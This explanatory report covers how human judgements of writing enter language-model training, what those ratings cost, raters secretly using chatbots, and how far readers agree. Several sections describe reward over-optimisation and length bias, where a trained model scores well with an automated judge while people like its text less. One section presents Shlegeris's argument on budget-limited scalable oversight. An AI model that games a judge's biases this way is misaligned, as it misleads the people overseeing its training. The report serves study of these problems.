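# Human judgement of writing quality in language-model training, and whether AI feedback can replace it

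## How do judgements of writing enter the training of a language model?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, they train the model to answer requests, and this is the stage that uses people's judgements of its writing. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters, who are paid or asked to judge model output, read alternative texts and say which is better. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of text they chose.

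Pretraining alone makes a model fluent but teaches it little about what a reader wants. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, continues a sentence that begins "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops. Training a model to imitate good human answers helps, but has limits. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that imitation training doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as picking a different synonym. It also teaches the model to copy weak human examples along with strong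 ones.

### The training pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that became standard. OpenAI used it, with about 40 contractors as raters, to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Writing was a large part of the job from the start, since nearly half of the customers' prompts were requests for new text. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach.

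In the first step, raters wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the pretrained model learned to imitate them.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater says which is better. The two texts, with a label for the preferred one, make a preference pair.
3. The pairs train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that stands in for the raters' judgement.
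4. The first model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the first model's internal numbers so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more probable.

Raters compare texts because people are poor at grading them on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that raters could not give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons proved almost as useful in tests on artificial tasks. Ouyang and colleagues sped things up by asking for a ranking of four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine settles 36 pairs, and the rater reads the prompt only once. (The 36 pairs overlap heavily, so they carry much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts would.)

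The fourth step needs a brake. If the only aim were a high score, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become 100 times as probable as it was, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses about 0.46 points of reward. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and the penalty is usually called a "KL penalty".

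Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the drift penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing into one way of writing, and it keeps the answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only style. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also subtracts a drift penalty from the preference score. It acknowledges that there is no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, except that earlier work did.

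### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices and the reward model supplies numbers, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which Lambert derives in full. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that the chance of winning a comparison is the item's share of the combined strength:

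P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so one writes each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A score gap of 1 means that a rater should prefer the higher-scoring text about 73% of the time.

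Training runs this in reverse. The choices are known, and the reward model's internal numbers must change until its scores make those choices probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

| Score gap between A and B | Predicted chance that a rater prefers A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
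| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose story A scores 2 and story B scores 1. If the rater chose A, the prediction was right but not certain, so training widens the gap slightly. If the rater chose B, training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as strongly. Over thousands of pairs, the scores settle where these adjustments balance. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues fixed one by setting the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

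The formula assumes that each text has a single strength and that disagreement is noise around it. This matters for prose because a 73% preference for story A can arise in two ways. Every reader may lean mildly towards A, or 73 readers in 100 may firmly prefer A while the other 27 just as firmly prefer B. Both cases produce the same gap of 1 in strength, and a model trained on that score will move towards A in both. Lambert notes more generally that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one number.

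### Why the reward model exists

Training uses a second model, the reward model, to score answers because there are far too many for raters to score themselves. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue short book excerpts in a chosen style, either cheerful or physically descriptive. For each style, raters made 5,000 choices, each time picking the best of four continuations. Reinforcement learning then used 2 million continuations, 400 for every human choice. Readers preferred the trained model's descriptive continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts with human rankings to fit their reward model, then 31,000 further prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning.

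Longer texts make the gap worse. In Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a model learned to write stories of 1,000 words, and training it directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judged samples. (The expert was itself a stronger AI model, standing in for a person.)

The reward model extrapolates from a limited set of human labels to score any amount of new text, while the writer model producing that text keeps changing. Developers can collect fresh comparisons of the writer model's latest answers and refit the reward model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues found that raters preferred the model trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one that used only the first batch. Fresh comparisons made no difference on the short style tasks.

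### Where a program can check the answer

Some tasks need no rater or reward model because a program can check the model's response. The resulting training signal is called a verifiable reward. In Lambert's mathematics example, the model must add up all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer from the response and compare it with 77. A match gets a reward of 1, and anything else gets 0. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code on test cases with known answers. For example, a Fibonacci function must return 55 for the tenth number.

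Such checks take almost no resources to run and are harder for a model to exploit than a learned score. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, writes that this reliability makes very long training runs possible, and notes that language models have improved quickly at skills that can be checked this way and less evenly at others.

Programs mostly can't check the quality of prose. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different models, and asks which is better. A program can count the lines or confirm that every sentence begins with the letter g, if the prompt demands that, and such constraints do serve as training signals. But no program can determine which poem is better. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, asking how one would give an objective reward for telling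 a joke. Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to people.

### Substitutes for the human rater

No program can check whether prose is good, so a judge has to read it, and developers have tried several automated judges. AI feedback means any training signal in which a model, rather than a person, judges the output.

The reward model described so far is the simplest kind. It reads the text once and outputs a score with no explanation. Its scores still derive from human judgement, because it was trained on people's choices.

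A newer kind of reward model writes out an assessment of the text before giving it a numerical score. Ye and Benton built one by training a small model to reproduce an expert's entire written assessment of each story, and found it much more robust than a version trained only on the expert's scores.

An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare or score texts without special training for the task. A widely used prompt, which Lambert reprints, instructs the judge to consider the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail of two answers, ignore their length and order, give a brief explanation, and then choose answer A, answer B or a tie. Wolfe describes other set-ups in which the judge grades a single text, say from 1 to 5, or receives a reference answer for comparison.

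The last device is the rubric, a written list of criteria against which a judge scores a text. Lambert gives one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Some of its ten criteria can be checked almost mechanically. For example, the response must include exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others require "informative and engaging language" or a sense of intrigue. An AI judge can mark each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is then the weighted share that the text meets. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1, a text that meets the first and third earns 6/9, or 0.67. Alternatively, the judge can consider the whole list and give one overall score. Wolfe observes that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion that a program can check. The criteria that matter most in writing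 tend to be those a program is least able to check, such as engaging language, so the judge must still decide whether a text meets them.

A language model can replace human judges at two points. It can score each new answer during training, with the score used as the reward. It can also supply the preference labels from which a reward model learns. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices are used in place of human preferences to train an ordinary reward model.

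Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the reverse. The difference matters more as the number of labels grows. If raters pick the better story only 70% of the time but err at random, ten thousand of their labels will still favour the better stories overall. An AI judge that tends to prefer longer stories will show the same bias across all its labels, and the reward model will learn to treat length as quality.

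### Two meanings of "replace"

The claim that a judge can replace human readers may mean that the judge agrees with them on a fixed set of texts. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of preference pairs on which two judges choose the same text. The claim may also mean that the judge remains a good guide while a model is trained to score well with it. Training needs this second property, which agreement on a fixed set of texts does not guarantee.

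Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, and the larger one agreed with raters on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries. Raters agreed with one another on 66.9%, so on those texts the reward model was nearly as good as another rater. They also trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the original model. Raters liked the results of light training. Under heavy training, the proxy reward, which is the automated score that training maximises in place of human judgement, became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. This is known as over-optimisation.

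A judge can have one of the two properties without the other because the texts it scores come from different sources. The texts in a fixed set weren't written with the judge in mind, so those that trigger its mistakes appear only by chance. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including texts that the judge overrates. The same reward model was biased towards length. When a human edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the better version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. On a fixed set this bias leads to a few misjudged pairs, but in training it can lead the model to make every summary longer.

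A judge's rate of agreement with human raters holds only for the texts it was measured on, even when no model has been trained against that judge. ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation. On the better summaries from models trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

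Ye and Benton call agreement on fixed texts a useful heuristic, and the rubrics that agreed better with their expert at the start usually led to better stories. But when they put worked examples of the expert's grading into the judge's prompt, the writer model over-optimised sooner than it did against rubrics, even though the judge could reach high agreement with the expert at the start. Testing whether a judge stays reliable during training takes more work than computing an agreement rate, because someone has to run the training and then have readers assess the new texts.

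## How much do human ratings cost, and why can they not keep pace with training?

People can judge a story well, but slowly. In Ye and Benton's story-writing run, an AI expert judged on the order of 100,000 stories. A person reading at 250 words a minute would take four minutes to read a 1,000-word story and might take another two to settle on a score.

100,000 stories × 6 minutes = 600,000 minutes = 10,000 hours

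Fifty raters working 40 hours a week would need five weeks for this single run. One journalism graduate in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) earned about $35 an hour for such work. At that rate, the wages would come to about $350,000.

A large AI company could afford that sum once, but the estimate is low. It covers only one reader per story, and each additional reader adds another 10,000 hours. Two minutes is enough to choose a score, but hardly enough to write the detailed critique that the AI expert produced before each of its scores. The estimate also covers only one run, which is rarely enough. Ye and Benton found that runs with identical data could turn out quite differently, so anyone comparing two training methods needs several runs of each.

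Hiring more raters shortens the five weeks only up to a point. The run had roughly 1,560 training steps, each using 64 stories, eight for each of eight prompts. The model writes the stories for each step only after it has been trained on the scores from the previous step, so raters can't work ahead. With 64 raters on call, each reading one story per step, a step still takes six minutes and the run about 156 hours, or four working weeks. Adding more raters would not make the run faster unless each step used more stories.

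Real labelling teams have been slower than this arithmetic suggests. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, fewer than 20 annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each preference pair. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Even at five minutes each, 3,000 labels would take only 250 hours, about a third of what 20 full-time people work in a week, so the annotators either worked part-time or spent much of their time on something other than choosing. At their pace, 100,000 pairs would take 33 to 50 weeks.

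Older projects had similar trouble with much shorter texts. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of at most 48 tokens, or about 35 words, and their training data took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison. The researchers also spent a lot of their own time instructing raters, answering questions in a chat room and checking their work. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. The dataset for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contains 31,250 human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, under a third of the number of judgements in the one story-writing run.

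### Why old labels wear out

Judgements that a developer has already paid for are hard to reuse as training continues. Scores don't carry over directly, because each one applies to a single story that the model will probably never write again. Preference pairs stay useful for longer, but they cover only the kinds of text that raters compared, and training changes the kind of text the model writes.

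If half of a model's early stories lose track of their plots, raters' choices will mostly separate coherent stories from incoherent ones. A few hundred training steps later, nearly every story may be coherent, and a reader would choose between them by the dialogue or the ending. The old labels are still correct, but they give little guidance on those qualities because few of the old choices depended on them.

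Ye and Benton tested this by training a writer model from scratch against successive versions of their reward model. Near the start of training, all the versions agreed with the expert about equally well. The version that had seen only the starting model's stories didn't bring the writer up to full performance, while versions updated on later stories did. (The later versions had also seen more stories in total, which may explain part of the difference.)

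New labels solve the problem, but each batch costs as much as the last. Ouyang and colleagues collected some comparisons of answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning, but most came from models trained only by imitation.

### Why longer texts make it worse

Longer texts take more time to compare, but each comparison still produces only one choice. At 250 words a minute, two 35-word summaries take about 17 seconds to read, two 1,000-word stories take eight minutes, and two 80,000-word novels take more than ten hours. Reading 100,000 such novels once each for a training run would take over 530,000 hours, or about 270 years of full-time work for one person.

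The choice also provides less information per word as texts get longer, because the reward model gives the whole text a single score. A fault in a 35-word text has few places to be, but a low score for a 1,000-word story may reflect a weak ending, a cliché in the second paragraph or a character whose name changes halfway through, and training requires many more scored stories to identify which. Raters could judge a long text section by section, but they would miss faults that appear only across the whole, such as an ending that doesn't follow from the opening.

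### Oversight as a problem of quantity

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has used this kind of arithmetic to make a general argument about scalable oversight, the search for ways to assess an AI system's outputs that still work when the system is very capable. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) considers the case where people could understand any particular output if they spent long enough on it, but the AI produces too many for them to do this for every one. It argues that this case is more central than the one people often picture, in which outputs are too subtle for any human to understand.

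A developer has to oversee a great many outputs, so it will spend only a small fraction of the project's money on each one. The amount spent on an output limits how subtle a problem the overseer can catch. If an expert needs a week to find a flaw and the budget allows ten minutes, the flaw will go unnoticed, just as it would if no human could understand it.

If a developer spends $100,000 on ratings for 100,000 stories, each story gets $1, which pays for 1.7 minutes of a rater's time at $35 an hour. That is less than half the time needed to read the story once. A rater could check the grammar and skim the opening but couldn't judge whether the ending works. The same budget would pay for 17 minutes on each of 10,000 stories, but the other 90,000 would go unread.

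Shlegeris also distinguishes low throughput, where a fixed budget doesn't buy enough labels, from high latency, where labels arrive too late. The ten thousand hours of reading are a throughput problem. Extra money does little to shorten the six-minute wait at every training step, which is a latency problem. Labelling in large batches avoids the wait, but the reward model then becomes outdated as the writer model changes between batches.

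Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn more from each label, in which case developers might do best with far fewer and much more expensive judgements. A related post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, also favours more efficient learning, on the grounds that even all the available human labour will not be enough to make AI systems robustly safe. Shlegeris's argument assumes that a person with enough time will judge an output well. More time plausibly helps a reviewer find a security hole in a program, but two careful readers may take all the time they want over a story and still disagree.

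### What a label costs

The best-known price comparison comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which estimates $0.67 for a human preference label on short summaries and $0.06 for an AI label. The AI price includes asking the model twice, with the summaries swapped the second time, to cancel any preference for the one it sees first. The human price assumes $0.11 per 50 words and 304 words per comparison. At that rate, a pair of 1,000-word stories would cost $4.40 to compare, and 100,000 pairs would cost $440,000. The estimates leave out rater training, experts' higher pay and the work of setting up the AI labeller.

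AI labels have since become much cheaper for simple tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels on TikTok comments cost 8.3 cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports a cost of one to two cents per synthetic preference pair, including both writing and judging the texts.

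The price gap narrows with the most expensive models. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares prices for marking which features of a product or service a text praises or criticises. Three crowd workers together cost £0.41 per example. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent, but GPT-5.2 Pro, allowed 10,000 tokens per example, would cost about $0.36. A judge that reasons at length about every story could easily use that many tokens. Even so, 100,000 such judgements would cost $36,000, about a tenth of the wages in the calculation above, and the model could run overnight.

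Human ratings also cost more once buyers check the work. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several, at a nominal $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers paid everyone but kept only the answers of reliable workers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Buyers can't easily tell a careless rater of prose from one with unusual taste, because opinions about prose, unlike answers to the pronoun task, can't be checked against a correct answer.

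Lambert says cheap AI labels made this kind of training possible for many people who couldn't afford it before. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human judgement later. One compromise is to have people rate the difficult cases and a model rate the rest.

### The market for expert raters

Good judges of prose cost more than crowd workers, and AI companies now recruit them in large numbers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor, a San Francisco company valued at $10 billion, pays around 30,000 professionals, including lawyers, doctors and cooks, by the hour to train models, often for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There are also jobs specifically for writers and journalists. Gizmodo's *xAI Wants to Hire Award-Winning Writers to Train Elon Musk’s Stupid AI* reports that Musk's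 company xAI advertised for people to "evaluate, refine, and create elite-level writing". The A.V. Club's *xAI is hiring the world's most overqualified "AI writing" babysitters* quotes the entry requirements, which included "verified novel publishing deals" or at least two produced feature films.

Mercor has advertised for journalists with more than four years' experience. 10x Team's similar advertisement, *Journalist* (2026), is for senior reporters who can spot gaps in reporting, editorial judgement and story structure. For comparison, *OpenAI Is Paying Ex-Investment Bankers $150 an Hour to Train Its AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a team of more than 100 people who build financial models for OpenAI. The data workers surveyed by the American union CWA are at the other end of the pay scale. The last column below multiplies each rate by the 10,000 hours of the story-writing run.

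| Raters | Hourly pay | Wages for 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Data workers, median (CWA) | $15 | $150,000 |
| Journalists on the platform Outlier (Nieman Lab) | $17–$35 | $170,000–$350,000 |
| Writers for xAI (Gizmodo) | $40–$125 | $400,000–$1.25 million |
| Journalists (Mercor) | $55–$100 | $550,000–$1 million |
| Senior journalists (10x Team) | €75–€130 | €750,000–€1.3 million |
| Former investment bankers (Shibu) | $150 | $1.5 million |

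These figures are what raters receive or what recruiters offer them, so any fee the recruiting company charges is extra. Raters' actual hourly earnings can also be much lower. Two-thirds of the workers in the CWA survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites two Outlier workers who said that, counting unpaid meetings and training, one made about $4 an hour and the other less than $5.

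Writers paid to rate text may not be judging its literary quality. The journalists who spoke to Nieman Lab said their work for Outlier involved a lot of fact-checking. One marks chatbot answers against a rubric in 30-minute blocks. For a cover letter, she checks that it uses the experience named in the job description, makes grammatical sense and has the right tone. More than half of the CWA respondents who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, which gives raters a good reason to skim.

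The work is also insecure. GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, began hiring "super raters" in 2023, and The Nation (2025) reports that it was soon hiring up to 20 a week. They included writers and teachers, many with advanced degrees. Goreja (2025) reports that more than 200 raters working on Google's AI lost their jobs without warning in 2025, and that some feared they had trained their own replacements. According to Tom's Hardware, Google was reportedly developing a model to rate AI responses, though many of the workers blamed the dismissals on their complaints about pay.

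### Raters who use AI

Low pay, short time limits and large amounts of text give raters a strong incentive to use a chatbot instead of reading the text themselves. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published two investigations of the people who rate OpenAI's models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation, they read the user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of replies. The guide explicitly covers style, asking for writing that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

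Cox (2026) published the second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, eight days later. Some of OpenAI's projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and their employers forbid them to use AI. Contractors told Cox that people constantly break the rule and lose their jobs for it. One, whose termination letter cited the "authenticity" of the work, explained, "I just needed a little boost." Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it removes any expert it catches using AI. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

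The article doesn't establish how common any of this is. The available measurements come from crowd work in which people write text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models for such tasks, and a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had bought written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some of it. Nine of the 155 respondents analysed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

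These percentages don't transfer directly to preference labels. Choosing between A and B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so workers may be less tempted to use AI, but cheating is much harder to catch when the answer is only a choice. OpenAI's contractors who check other contractors' work look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion, and only the last of these can be checked without written text. Cox reports that their instructions ban AI detectors as unreliable. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that many detection methods need text and so don't suit multiple-choice labels. A written critique, like the one in Project Lily, gives a reviewer some text to examine.

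A buyer whose raters secretly use AI pays human rates for AI feedback. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes this point about crowd work in general, noting that the buyer could have prompted a model directly, probably for less. The harm to training depends on how the raters cheat. Suppose readers prefer story A to story B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward-score gap of 1. If 30% of the labels come from people clicking at random, A wins only 66% of the comparisons and the gap shrinks to 0.67, but the reward model still ranks A first.

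Labels from a chatbot can create a preference that readers don't have. If readers like two stories equally, but 30% of the labels come from a model that picks the longer one 80% of the time, the longer story wins 59% of the comparisons and the reward model learns to score it about 0.36 higher. Buying more labels from the same workforce won't remove that gap.

Hidden AI use by raters also distorts tests of whether AI judges can replace people, because these tests treat the purchased labels as the human standard. Suppose an AI judge agrees with real readers on 65% of pairs and with another chatbot's labels on 90%. If chatbots made 30% of the labels in a dataset, the measured agreement would be 72.5%. The judge would appear closer to human taste than it is, and the buyer could not easily detect the error.

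## Do readers agree on what good writing is?

Readers agree about good writing more often than chance would predict, but not often enough to rely much on one reader's judgement. The classic evidence is a study from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which designs American school and university exams. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) collected grades from 53 distinguished readers on 300 essays by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They chose from nine grades. The researchers let them use their own standards to see how educated people differ when nobody tells them what to look for.

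Of the 300 essays, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a single unusual reader can add another grade to those an essay received. A fairer measure is correlation, which is 1 when two readers' grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. If grades follow a bell curve, two such readers would agree on which of two randomly chosen essays is better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

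Some of the disagreement had a pattern. Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that can find groups of readers whose grades tend to rise and fall together, and identified five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the qualities that set them apart as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. A reader who marks down bad spelling and a reader who rewards a fresh idea can each be consistent and still give the same essay very different grades. Sharing a profession didn't give readers the same taste. A lawyer's grades, for example, were slightly closer to the English teachers' grades than to other lawyers'.

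More than half of the variation came from random error or the personal preferences of individual readers rather than the schools. An earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), also found considerable general agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, but its three groups were so weak that they might have arisen by chance.

Later scholars of writing assessment, including Haswell, criticised the 1961 study as reductive and blamed it for the many grading rubrics that followed. In a later, more sympathetic review, Haswell argues that Diederich meant the categories as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences, rather than as a way to give each essay a single score. Language-model training needs a single score for each piece of writing, which Diederich apparently wanted to avoid.

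### How many readers make a reliable score

Averaging several readers' grades cancels out some of their personal quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published in 1910, gives the size of the improvement. Suppose each grade is the sum of the essay's shared merit, on which all readers agree, and a personal deviation that is independent from reader to reader. If the total variance of the grades is 1 and two readers' grades correlate at r, merit accounts for r of the variance and personal deviation for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k readers leaves the merit part alone and divides the variance of the deviations by k. Reliability is the share of the average's variance that comes from merit:

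reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine readers with a correlation of 0.31 between them, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average score a reliability of 2.79 / 3.48, or 0.80. A second panel of nine similar readers would then produce averages that correlate at 0.80 with the first panel's.

| Readers per essay | Reliability of the average grade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
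| 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

Having nine people read each story would increase the reading in Ye and Benton's story-writing run from 10,000 hours to 90,000, and the wages, at $35 an hour, to $3.15 million. Training can work with fewer readers per story, but finding out whether one particular story is better than another requires all nine.

The formula holds only if the readers' deviations are independent. Nine readers who all care mainly about ideas will agree well with one another, but their average will reliably measure their shared taste rather than the taste of all 53 readers. Averaging also doesn't remove biases that nearly all raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. The correlation also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. These essays ranged from weak to strong, which makes agreement easier. Stories from a single model are probably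 closer in quality, so a panel would need more readers to rank them equally well.

### The ceiling on agreement

Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time when comparing model outputs. For Stiennon and colleagues' news summaries, the rate was 66.9%. This disagreement limits how well any automated judge, even one that makes no mistakes, can score when tested against single human labels.

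Suppose that for every pair there is a consensus choice, the text that most readers would prefer, and that each reader picks it with probability p. Two readers agree if both pick the consensus text, which has probability p², or if both pick the other one, which has probability (1 − p)². Therefore

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

p = ½ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

With agreement of 73%, the square root of 0.46 is about 0.68, so p, the chance that a single reader picks the consensus text, is about 0.84. Even a judge that always picked the consensus text would therefore match only about 84% of single readers' labels. For the news summaries, that limit is about 79%. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored 66.5%, more than 12 points below the limit.

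This calculation assumes that readers choose independently, that nobody calls a tie and that p is the same for every pair. The last assumption is false, since some pairs are easy and others are close. Suppose readers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Two readers still agree 73% of the time, because they always agree on the easy pairs and agree by chance on half of the others. A perfect judge would also match a single reader's label only 73% of the time, because it could do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. With agreement of 73%, the ceiling therefore lies between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs.

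Developers can get more consistent labels by asking more people to judge each pair of texts. If each of three independent readers picks the consensus text 84% of the time, their majority vote picks it about 93% of the time. Developers can also discard the pairs that divide readers. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a test set of creative writing with 11 expert annotators. The annotators spent eight hours learning a rubric, practising on 50 examples and discussing their disagreements, then scored texts from 0 to 3. A pair entered the test set only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

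Such a procedure produces cleaner labels, but some of the agreement comes from training the annotators and some from selecting the examples, and Diederich's study did neither. A judge that does well on a filtered set can recognise the clearer differences in quality, by the standard the annotators learned, but it hasn't been tested on the close calls, where readers' tastes differ most.

### Expert readers and lay readers

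In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same pairs of texts to expert and lay readers. They tested whether readers with professional training agree with each other more than lay readers do, and whether they prefer different texts.

The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. They paid the writers $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words, written in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of what should happen in the excerpt. They had no time limit.

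AI models did the same task in two ways. In the prompted condition, three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers. In the fine-tuned condition, the researchers further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained each copy to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages that the human writers had imitated.

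This gave 240 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt, 150 with prompted AI and 90 with fine-tuned AI. Three of the MFA writers and about 20 college-educated lay readers from the crowd-work platform Prolific read each pair. The writers never judged their own work, and no reader knew which excerpt a person had written. In one task, readers chose the better-written excerpt. In another, they saw the famous author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style. They also explained each choice in two or three sentences.

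| AI excerpt and question | Expert readers choosing AI | Lay readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports its results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than win rates. It reports a six- to eight-fold preference among experts for human writing over prompted AI. But its ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. If AI wins a share w of the comparisons, the odds ratio is [w / (1 − w)]². An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means a win rate of 27% for AI, so the experts preferred the human excerpt by a little under three to one. The table's percentages for fine-tuned AI are the paper's own estimates,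 and those for prompted AI are converted from its odds ratios with this formula.

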